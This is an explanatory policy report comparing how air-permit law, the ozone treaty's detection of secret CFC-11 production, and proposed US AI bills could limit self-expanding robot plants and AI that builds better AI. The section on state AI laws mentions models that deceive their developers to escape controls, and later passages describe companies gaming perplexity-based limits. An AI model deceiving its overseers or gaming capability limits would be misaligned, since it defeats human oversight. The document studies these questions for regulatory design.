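Owners usually calculate the change in emissions themselves, with some freedom in method. In 2010 the utility DTE spent $65 million overhauling a coal-fired unit in Monroe, Michigan. It forecast higher emissions but attributed them to growing demand for electricity. The rules let an owner exclude emissions from demand growth that the old equipment could have met. The government sued, and a federal appeals court twice overturned rulings in DTE's favour, in 2013 and 2017. The operator of a robot plant could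 likewise attribute its growth to new orders. An authority would do better to limit the plant's actual output than to argue about why it grew.

### Small projects and large repairs

An owner could add three furnaces, each emitting 30 tons a year, as three separate projects. Emissions would rise by 90 tons, but no single project would reach the 40 tons that trigger netting. To prevent this, the EPA combines projects that have a substantial technical or economic connection. It issued this policy in 2009, suspended it, and brought it into force in 2018. Officials presume that projects three or more years apart are separate.

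The policy works best when one piece of equipment is useless without another. If a new furnace needs a bigger conveyor, nobody can plausibly call the conveyor an independent project. The policy is harder to apply to robots, because each one is useful as soon as it starts work, even if no more are added.

Owners can also describe an upgrade as maintenance, since the rules exempt "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". In the late 1980s Wisconsin Electric planned to replace major parts of its ageing Port Washington power station to keep it running well past its scheduled retirement. The EPA considered the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, and decided that it was not routine. An appeals court agreed in 1990.

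That test requires judgement in every case, so in 2003 the EPA tried to replace it with a cost threshold. Replacing equipment would have counted as routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the value of the whole unit, so an owner could have rebuilt a unit almost completely in five or six stages. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change".

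The Supreme Court settled a related argument in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Between 1988 and 2000, Duke carried out 29 projects at eight coal-fired plants, mostly replacing or redesigning sets of boiler tubes. The repaired boilers could run for more hours a year, but their hourly emissions did not increase. Duke argued that a project counted as a modification only if it raised the hourly emission rate, and the lower courts agreed.

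Repairs can increase a boiler's yearly emissions without changing its hourly rate. A boiler that emits 1,000 pounds an hour for 6,000 hours a year emits 3,000 tons. If repairs let it run for 7,500 hours, it emits 3,750 tons. The Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could measure the yearly total, although another part of the Act used an hourly test for a similar term. An authority over robot plants would also have to choose between hourly and yearly measures, because a repair that lets robots work through the night increases a plant's capacity even if the number of robots stays the same.

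The government sued Duke in 2000, and the two sides settled in 2015. By then Duke had closed 11 of the 13 boilers still in dispute. A fifteen-year lawsuit would not control a plant that doubles every year unless a court stopped expansion while it considered the case.

### Limits that exist on paper

An owner can also avoid review by agreeing to run a plant below full capacity. If the machinery plant accepted a limit of 2,400 hours a year on its new furnace, the furnace's potential emissions would fall from 88 tons to 24. With the 15 tons from the faster line, the project would total 39 tons and need no major permit. The furnace would have to stand idle for almost three-quarters of the year, and someone would have to check that the plant kept to the limit.

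In a 1987 case against the wood-panel maker Louisiana-Pacific, a federal court in Colorado ruled that a limit on yearly emissions alone does not reduce a plant's potential to emit, but that limits on hours, materials or production can. These limits are easier to check, since an inspector can read an hour meter more easily than reconstruct a year's pollution. EPA guidance from 1989 also recommends limits that apply over a month or less, because an inspector would have to wait until the end of the year to find a violation of a yearly limit.

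If an owner later gets a limit relaxed and the plant becomes a major source only for that reason, it must go through the full review as though it had not been built yet. This removes much of the benefit of promising to stay small and changing the promise after construction. For a robot plant, a promise to build no more than 1,000 robots a year would be a weak limit on its own. A limit on monthly deliveries of reducers would be easier to check.

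### xAI's turbines around Memphis

The owner may not begin "actual construction" before receiving a permit. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026), the ban covers permanent work on polluting equipment, such as foundations and underground pipes. An important current test of the ban involves gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. The NAACP alleges that xAI, now part of SpaceX, first ran turbines without permits at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI then built a larger plant less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2.

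An xAI subsidiary bought the Southaven site in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI executive wrote to Mississippi's regulator about using gas turbines there, and four days later the regulator replied that the turbines would need no permit. It called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The turbines were hard to move, since each weighed more than 200,000 pounds and was about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The NAACP points out that the state's rules exempt mobile sources but not temporary ones.

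xAI's plan grew in stages. Three turbines were on the site on 1 August, and later that month the company's consultants told the state to expect 16. The planned total rose to 18 in September and was 27 by 18 December. The number had reached 57 by mid-May 2026, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, and it peaked at 69. If the state had required a permit for each batch, xAI would have had a reason to keep the batches small.

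The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. That averages 63 tons each, so four typical turbines would have been enough to require a permit. Only the smaller models had the catalytic equipment that removes most of the NOx.

In January 2026 the EPA stated in new turbine standards that a turbine mounted on a trailer can still count as stationary. Later that month the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. Its report, *'A different set of rules'*, describes 15 turbines running without permits. Neither the EPA nor the state stopped the turbines, so the NAACP sued in April under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Act.

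In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, citing a Pentagon declaration that the military relied on xAI's model. The department also argued that the EPA had used its discretion not to enforce the permit rules. Greenberg Traurig replies that discretion normally concerns how to respond to a violation, but here neither regulator had required a permit in the first place.

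The court refused the department's request on 19 October. The department then sought a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the state's contrary view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

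The exemption's 12-month limit had meanwhile become largely nominal. Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that a state order of 30 July let 13 of the turbines run past the deadline. None of the 69 turbines had an air permit. The company had removed 11 by the end of August (Hardiman 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*) and says it will remove the rest by July 2027.

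A permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity will replace them. The state granted the plant's permit in March 2026 and upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). The state also alleges that an xAI subsidiary began building a data centre in Southaven without the necessary water permits (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, 2026).

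The possible fines are small compared with the project. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) puts those for the water violations at 0.03 per cent of xAI's $20 billion investment in Mississippi data centres. The maximum air penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one violation. But if the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which might change a company's plans.

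Building first also made the turbines harder to shut down. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that closing them would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The NASA team had worried that people would not switch off machines they depended on, and within a year of the first turbine's arrival in Southaven, officials were citing such dependence as a reason to keep the turbines running.

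The Southaven case continued only because private citizens could sue and a judge did not have to accept the regulator's interpretation. A law on robot plants should probably include both protections. Outsiders would also need a way to see what was happening, as the NAACP did through aerial photographs and the consultants' emails.

### Delay, cost and old plants

Critics of New Source Review say it delays useful projects. The Act gives officials one year to decide on a complete application. Resources for the Future, a research institute, put the average time for power plants and refineries between 2002 and 2014 at about 14 months. Preparing an application takes more time, and opponents can appeal the decision.

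Southaven only partly supports this complaint. The permanent plant got its permit about eight months after xAI's subsidiary bought the site, which is quick for a power station of that size. But xAI had installed 27 temporary turbines in under five months, and a company racing its competitors may consider eight months too long even when officials work quickly.

Review can also keep old plants running. Congress exempted existing plants until their owners modified them, so an owner could avoid the cost of modern controls by leaving an old plant as it was. The economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the threat of review reduced investment at older coal-fired plants. But they found no clear effect on fuel efficiency or emissions, which weakens the claim that review made the air dirtier.

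Requiring expansion permits for robot plants would create a similar incentive if existing plants were exempt. Their owners would have an advantage over newcomers and a reason to get more work out of the machines they had. An authority could avoid this by applying the same limit to every plant from the start, though existing owners would resist.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The EPA has been trying to let construction start sooner. In September 2025 it issued guidance that previewed a change in the meaning of "begin actual construction", according to Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure*. It proposed the formal rule in May 2026. Under the proposal, as described in EPA (2026), owners could build parts that emit nothing, such as certain cement pads, wiring and pipes, before getting a permit. They would still need the permit before installing the polluting equipment.

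The proposal is sensible if pollution is the only concern, because a concrete pad does not pollute the air. It would also save time when approval is likely. But an owner who has spent millions on foundations has a stronger argument against refusal, and local officials may not want to leave a half-built site empty. The NAACP's evidence of construction at Southaven included concrete pads and electrical and gas lines, some of which resemble the work the proposal would allow.

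An equivalent rule for a robot plant would let the owner put up the building and connect the power but not install machine tools or start any robots. As with Iran's centrifuges without rotors, this would be reasonably safe only while someone outside the plant withheld a part it could not make. Otherwise the owner could fill the finished building with machines before an inspector arrived.

The EPA also wants faster decisions on operating permits, which large plants need in addition to construction permits. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* explains that the agency no longer considers itself bound to take the full 45 days to review each permit. If it finishes early, the public's 60 days to object still start when the 45 days end. Shortening official review without shortening the time for objections seems a good model for any authority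 that has to work quickly.

### A plant that never stops expanding

New Source Review assumes that an owner plans a project, builds it and then stops for a while. A self-expanding plant would add machines continuously. Suppose the law required a permit for any project that added 100 robots, and a plant with 1,000 robots doubled every year. If the owner treated each week's output as a separate project, the first would add only 13 robots. No project would reach 100 robots and need a permit until the plant had about 7,500, nearly three years later.

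If the authority instead counted all the robots added since the last permit, the plant would reach the threshold in about seven weeks. This rule would be fairer and much harder to evade, but the plant would have to apply for permits repeatedly. Each application would take 14 months, so unless the plant had to stop and wait, it would more than double while officials considered the first one.

Since 2002, the EPA has let owners accept a limit on a whole plant's emissions of a pollutant instead of having every change reviewed. The limit usually lasts ten years and equals the plant's recent emissions plus the amount that counts as significant. The owner can rearrange or replace equipment without New Source Review as long as total emissions stay under the limit, but must monitor all the plant's emissions of that pollutant. This is a capacity budget inside a permit system, and it suits a plant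 that changes constantly. A robot plant could have a ceiling of 10,000 robots, adjusted for how much work each one does, and need approval only to raise it.

Permits for projects built in phases are one way to allow some growth. The EPA's rules require officials to review the pollution controls at least 18 months before each independent phase begins. If a plant doubled every year, it would be only about a third as large at that review as at the start of the phase. It would be better to set the phases by size. An operator might get approval in principle to grow from 1,000 robots to 8,000, but have to stop at 2,000 and again at 4,000 until an inspector had checked the ledger and released the next set of keys or control modules.

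A limit on one plant can miss expansion elsewhere. The EPA normally treats facilities as a single source only if they belong to the same industrial group, are under common control and stand on adjoining or nearby land. In 2012 a federal appeals court refused to let the agency treat a Michigan gas-processing plant and wells scattered over 43 square miles as a single source merely because they worked together. The rule is reasonable for local air pollution but would be a poor one for robots, because an operator could keep every site below the threshold by sending each new batch to another town. A permit for robots would have to cover all the robots an operator controls, wherever they are.

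## The ban on ozone-depleting gases and the secret production of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, sets national limits on gases that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Because the limits apply to whole countries, a company cannot escape them by spreading production over several sites. The best-known of these gases are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. But in the 2010s somebody secretly made a large amount of CFC-11, and scientists discovered it by measuring the air thousands of kilometres away.

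### Counting gas at the factory and the border

Each country reports how much of each gas it made, imported and exported during the year. The treaty text on the Ozone Secretariat's website defines consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Nobody has to count what refrigerator makers or foam factories use. The equation also needs no figures for opening or closing stock, because gas in a warehouse counts as consumed in the year a plant made it. This keeps the reports simple, since a country has far fewer chemical plants and ports than users of the gas.

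The treaty's definition of production leaves out gas that a country destroys by an approved method and gas "entirely used as feedstock", meaning that a factory turns it into another chemical. Countries multiply the tonnes of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Under Ozone Secretariat rules, they then add up the results for each group of gases. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary country that makes two CFCs.

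| Tonnes in one year | CFC-11 | CFC-113 |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Destroyed | −500 | 0 |
| Used as feedstock | 0 | −3,000 |
| Production | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Ozone-depleting potential | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted production** | **9,500** | **1,600** |

The country's total production is 11,100 weighted tonnes. If it also imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 2,500, its consumption is:

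11,100 + 1,000 − 2,500 = 9,600

According to the encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol*, developed countries had to freeze both figures at their 1986 levels in July 1989, cut them by 75 per cent by 1994 and reach zero by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero. If the imaginary country was a developed one with a 1986 level of 12,000 tonnes for each figure, its figures would have been legal in 1990 but more than three times the limit in 1994. Limiting both figures stops a country from meeting its target by closing its own plants and importing the gas instead.

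### The exemption for feedstock

The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, published by the Ozone Secretariat, did not exempt feedstock. Governments added the exemption later because it seemed harmless. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that experts expected plants to leak only about 0.5 per cent of the gas into the air. They also expected feedstock use to decline, because one major feedstock, carbon tetrachloride, was used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be banned.

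Both expectations were wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and plants now typically lose 3.6 per cent of their feedstock. With 2.6 times the volume and seven times the assumed loss rate, leakage is about 19 times what the experts' assumption implied for 2000. Part of the growth came from making the gases that replaced CFCs. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Luke Western, one of the researchers, compared this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

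If these losses continue, Reimann and colleagues expect ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level over the middle latitudes in about 2073, seven years later than if plants lost only 0.5 per cent. The delay could be 6 to 11 years, depending mainly on how fast feedstock use grows. The treaty does not limit feedstock use, but countries must report it, so researchers could see the growth in the official figures.

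An exemption like the one for feedstock would do much more harm in a law on robot plants. More than 95 per cent of feedstock turns into something else, whereas a robot that builds other robots remains and can build more. Most of a self-expanding system's output goes into making further output, so a law that exempted internal use would not cover the system's growth.

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 robots, and each can build one more robot a year. The plant sells a tenth of its output and keeps the rest. If the law counts only sales, the plant reports 100 robots in the first year and about 2,600 over five years, while its own stock grows to nearly 25,000. If it sold nothing, it would report no production while its stock doubled every year. China's draft rule comes close to this mistake because it requires a code only before a robot leaves the factory. A safer exemption would cover only parts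 that end up in a finished robot, because the robot is already counted.

### A gas that declined too slowly

By 2010, CFC-11 emissions should have come only from old products, because countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Foam and old equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes, which scientists call the "bank", and this leaked out slowly.

Atmospheric measurements can be used to calculate CFC-11 emissions because sunlight destroys the gas at a fairly steady rate, about 2 per cent a year. Emissions equal the amount destroyed minus the fall in the amount in the air. Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the total falls by 46,000 tonnes, emissions were 54,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 33,000 tonnes, emissions were 67,000 tonnes.

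In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used measurements from remote stations run by NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, to estimate CFC-11 emissions. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012, but then the decline slowed by half. Using their simplest model, they estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year before the slowdown to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

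Montzka and colleagues concluded that changes in high-altitude winds, which might have slowed the destruction of the gas, could account for up to half of the estimated increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and computer models reproduced that growth only when emissions rose.

Demolition of old buildings, which releases CFC-11 from foam, was an unlikely cause. The bank would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) notes that air trapped in old polar snow, from before industry made the gas, contains essentially none, so natural sources were not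 responsible either. That left secret production as the most likely cause.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The first clue to the source came from measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, autumn air that contained extra CFC-11 also contained extra industrial gases of other kinds, particularly ones that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. These measurements could not locate the source precisely, because Hawaii is so far away that plumes from different places mix before they arrive.

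Stations closer to the source can locate emissions more precisely. The Gosan station, on a South Korean island facing the East China Sea, recorded larger spikes of CFC-11 from 2013 to 2017. Scientists use weather data to calculate where the air in each spike had been, then work out which pattern of emissions best explains all the measurements. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Matt Rigby and colleagues that traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, but nobody has located the rest.

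The missing share may have come from places without suitable stations. Two networks, NOAA's and the international AGAGE, monitor the atmosphere as a whole well, but Chipperfield and colleagues point out that relatively few regions have stations that can identify local sources. In a University of Bristol (2021) press release, Ray Weiss, a leader of AGAGE, said governments were taking steps to expand coverage. Governments were still negotiating in November 2026, when a treaty meeting in Kigali ended without a decision on new stations, partly because they could not agree on arrangements for the host countries.

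The same meeting discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match reported emissions. Governments asked for more research and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily. Outside measurements can show that official figures are wrong, but governments can take years to agree on a response.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit campaign group, reported that Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make foam. Its *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* describes laboratory tests that confirmed the gas in samples. Some manufacturers told the New York Times that they used CFC-11 because a legal alternative, HCFC-141b, was scarce and increasingly expensive, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. China was phasing out HCFC-141b too, and the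 tighter limits on it had increased demand for CFC-11, which was already banned.

### What enforcement achieved

Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that officials had rarely inspected foam factories, and that factory owners told the campaigners it was easy to hide the evidence. After the 2018 findings, China inspected 1,172 businesses. The following year it posted officers around the clock at all 16 makers of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, according to the State Council of China's *Environmental authority promises stronger fight against ozone depletion*. Watching the raw material was probably the better method, because 16 plants are much easier to supervise than a whole foam industry. China also told the Ozone Secretariat that it was installing online monitors at plants that produce carbon tetrachloride as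 a by-product, and offering rewards for reporting offences.

Inspectors found little illegal gas. China's environment ministry counted 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production from 2010 to 2018 and destroyed about 84 tonnes, according to the Cooling Post, a trade news site. The extra emissions from eastern China averaged about 7,000 tonnes a year, so 84 tonnes was about four days' worth. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the inspectors, who can seize only what a plant has not yet sold, but it suggests that they missed much of the production.

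Global emissions still fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021. That was about the level before the secret production began, and the fall came before the pandemic. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of it. Many owners probably stopped production before an inspector reached them, once they knew that the government was looking and that other countries could measure the emissions. According to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test" of the treaty, which the treaty appeared to have passed.

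### Why the method was slow

Emissions began rising in 2013, Montzka and colleagues published their finding in May 2018, and emissions returned to normal in 2019, so the oversight lag was about six years. The lag did limited harm to the ozone layer because the secret production did not compound. Chipperfield and colleagues expect that production to delay global recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years. A robot plant that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in six years.

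Much of the delay in detection arose because CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the air, so a year of illegal emissions barely changed the total. Old foam and equipment were also leaking several times as much CFC-11 as the new production added, and scientists needed years of data to separate the two sources.

The measurements also showed only roughly how much CFC-11 the secret plants were making. Most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years, so production must have exceeded the extra emissions. Montzka and colleagues estimate that production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. An authority with an equally uncertain estimate of a robot plant's size would know that the operator was cheating, but the plant could be up to four times as large as the low end of the estimate.

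CFC-11 was nevertheless well suited to measurement from abroad. It has no large natural source, it mixes through the whole atmosphere, and stations in other countries could measure it without China's permission. Nuclear inspectors in Iran, by contrast, needed Iran to give them access.

### The traces of a hidden factory

Without a gas to measure, outsiders would have to look for a robot plant's heat, electricity use, traffic and purchases. Heat and electricity use provide nearly the same information, because almost all the power a factory uses ends up as heat. If a plant the size of the one in Liuzhou drew 5 megawatts, it would give off about 360 watts per square metre of floor, which a thermal camera might well detect on a cold night. But a plastics factory using the same power could look identical. Floodlight's thermal camera was useful at Southaven because people already knew the machines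 there were turbines and only needed to find out whether they were running.

Traffic would reveal even less. If each robot weighed 70 kilograms, the parts for 10,000 robots would weigh 700 tonnes, or 35 full 20-tonne lorry loads. Even if bulky packaging tripled the number of loads, the plant would receive only about two a week. A plant that kept its robots would send out very little, which might look odd for a factory that used so much power, but a warehouse next door could disguise this.

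Purchases are the most distinctive trace if few other businesses buy the same things. Purchases of carbon tetrachloride were a good trace in China because making CFC-11 requires the chemical and the country had only 16 manufacturers of it. The nearest equivalents for robots are precision reducers and the machines that grind them, but these have many legitimate buyers, and the trace would weaken as closure rose.

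Weak traces can be useful in combination. Suppose a country has 100,000 ordinary factories and ten hidden robot plants. A satellite survey flags nine of the hidden plants, but also 1 per cent of the ordinary factories, or 1,000 false alarms. If a search of purchase records is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated, about eight hidden plants and ten ordinary factories will appear on both lists. Inspectors could visit all 18 in a week or two. In practice, the combined list would be longer because the mistakes would overlap. A busy electronics factory, for example, might look suspicious in both searches.

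People are another source of evidence. Foam makers talked to campaigners and journalists, and China offered rewards to employees who reported their own companies. A self-expanding plant would have few employees who could report it, so an authority might have to rely on the plant's suppliers, repair engineers and neighbours.

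## Proposed limits on AI that builds better AI

No self-expanding plant exists yet, but American lawmakers and AI companies are already arguing about a similar loop in software. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Full "recursive self-improvement" would mean that they did all of it without people. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that this was not happening, although AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

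By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would limit this loop, and the companies' own limits were voluntary. The main provisions of these proposals apply to AI models and their developers, not to robots or factories. But a regulator of AI development would face some of the same problems as a regulator of robot plants, including output that never leaves the company.

### How AI and factories would speed each other up

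AI would speed up factories by directing their machines. Suppose the number of robots in a plant doubles every year, and better software lets each robot do 30 per cent more work every year. The plant's capacity then grows 2.6-fold a year (2 × 1.3), so it doubles about every nine months instead of every twelve.

Factories would speed up AI by making more chips, data centres and power stations. This effect is slower than AI's effect on factories, because a company can copy a new model to every robot overnight but needs years to build a chip plant. It barely exists in 2026, since people still build the chip plants.

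An operator could still increase output under a limit on AI alone by building more robots that were already good enough, or under a limit on robots alone by using better AI to get more work out of each one. Today a limit on AI would probably slow factory growth more than a limit on robots would, because robots cannot yet do most of the jobs in a plant. Once robots could do those jobs, freezing the AI would no longer stop plants from multiplying.

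### The bills in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would have advanced models tested and could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

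*Reason* magazine reported in November that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would measure | Check before a company proceeds | Power to halt |
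|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Model capabilities and risks | Official approval before release | Regulator can block dangerous models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill | Model capabilities and risks | Official tests, but no binding safety standards | Regulator can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Model capabilities and risks | Official tests, with evaluators inside companies | Regulator can block dangerous models and limit the pace of growth |
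| Sanders–Casar bill | Bill | Superintelligence and its "precursor" traits | Ban instead of a permit | Pause in advanced development |
| Casar's narrower ban | Idea for the next Congress | AI that builds better AI | Ban instead of a permit | Ban on that kind of development |
| Altman–Brockman limits | Voluntary proposal | How well models predict text, with other measures | Evidence of adequate safeguards at each limit | Each company stops itself |

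A licence for release would miss much of the work that lets AI build better AI, because the model that matters most for self-improvement is the one a company gives its own researchers, and the company may never release it. The feedstock exemption left a similar gap in the treaty on ozone-depleting gases. The SAFE AI Act looks the most useful of the three bills against self-improvement because evaluators inside the company could see models that it kept for itself.

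Most of its measures would also take 18 months to begin. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with 50% success doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the tasks would double in length five times, becoming 32 times as long, before most of the rules applied. A robot plant that doubled every year would grow 2.8-fold in the same period. Task length and plant size are different measures, but a law on AI clearly has less time to take effect.

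The regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, argues that an approval requirement is effective only if CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, can keep up with every new frontier model. It adds that, with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. There would probably be far more robot plants than AI developers, so applications could overwhelm their regulator, as they overwhelmed the War Production Board.

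Private auditors are the other option. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, under which licensed outside organisations would have audited developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation, which a leading AI company could easily pay. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. A House bill from July relies less on fines and would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

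Companies are also trying to shape the rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Some state rules on advanced AI are already law, notably California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their definitions with those in the June federal draft. The state laws mostly count an event as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes actual harm, such as death or property loss, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to escape controls. The federal draft did not require actual harm. That would suit robot plants better, because an operator who secretly doubled a plant might not hurt anyone until long after inspectors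 should have known.

### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

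To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model some text and record the probability p that it assigns to each word that actually comes next. (In practice they use "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) They then average −ln p over the whole text to get the "loss":

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its loss is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives every correct word a probability of one in six has a loss of 1.79 and a perplexity of 6. A limit might forbid a company from going below a perplexity of 6 until it can monitor its models well enough.

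This has advantages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after "pretraining", the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's. Two rivals therefore released numbers that companies normally keep secret, while many factory regulators need a court order to get that much disclosure.

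But Kaplan objects to basing limits on loss. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a company rewards a model for solving problems or writing working code. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning.

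Chinese smelters did much the same when they raised the current in pots that officials had already approved, but officials could at least measure the output by weighing the aluminium. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining loss with other measurements. This partly answers Kaplan, because a company would find it harder to game several measures at once. Good measures are hard to find, however, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

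A limit on the number of robots would be easier to check than a limit on perplexity, because two inspectors who count the same robots should get the same number. They might still disagree about how much work the robots could do.

### Counting computing power and chips

Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a cap should cover. They prefer to exclude some safety research and product work, so that companies can keep improving safety and people outside the companies can keep using the models, though counting everything an AI company does would be simpler. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies would relabel their projects to escape the cap.

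The cap would have to limit the amount of computing a company uses to improve its models, not only the share. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60 per cent of them for this purpose. A rule that cuts the share to 30 per cent reduces the number from 60,000 to 30,000. If the company doubles its chips the following year, 30 per cent is 60,000 again. A rule that let a robot plant use only a tenth of its output for expansion would fail in the same way, because a tenth of a growing output also grows.

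Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that an AI company record how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Zaccone and colleagues recommended a statistic similar to the first for humanoids, the share of robot manufacturing that robots do. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check its figures from inside the company, but until they do, the figures are self-reported.

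International proposals concentrate on chips, which are easier to find than software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a monitored site. The two numbers fit together. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at most, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 16 hidden chips would reach the limit after:

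10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

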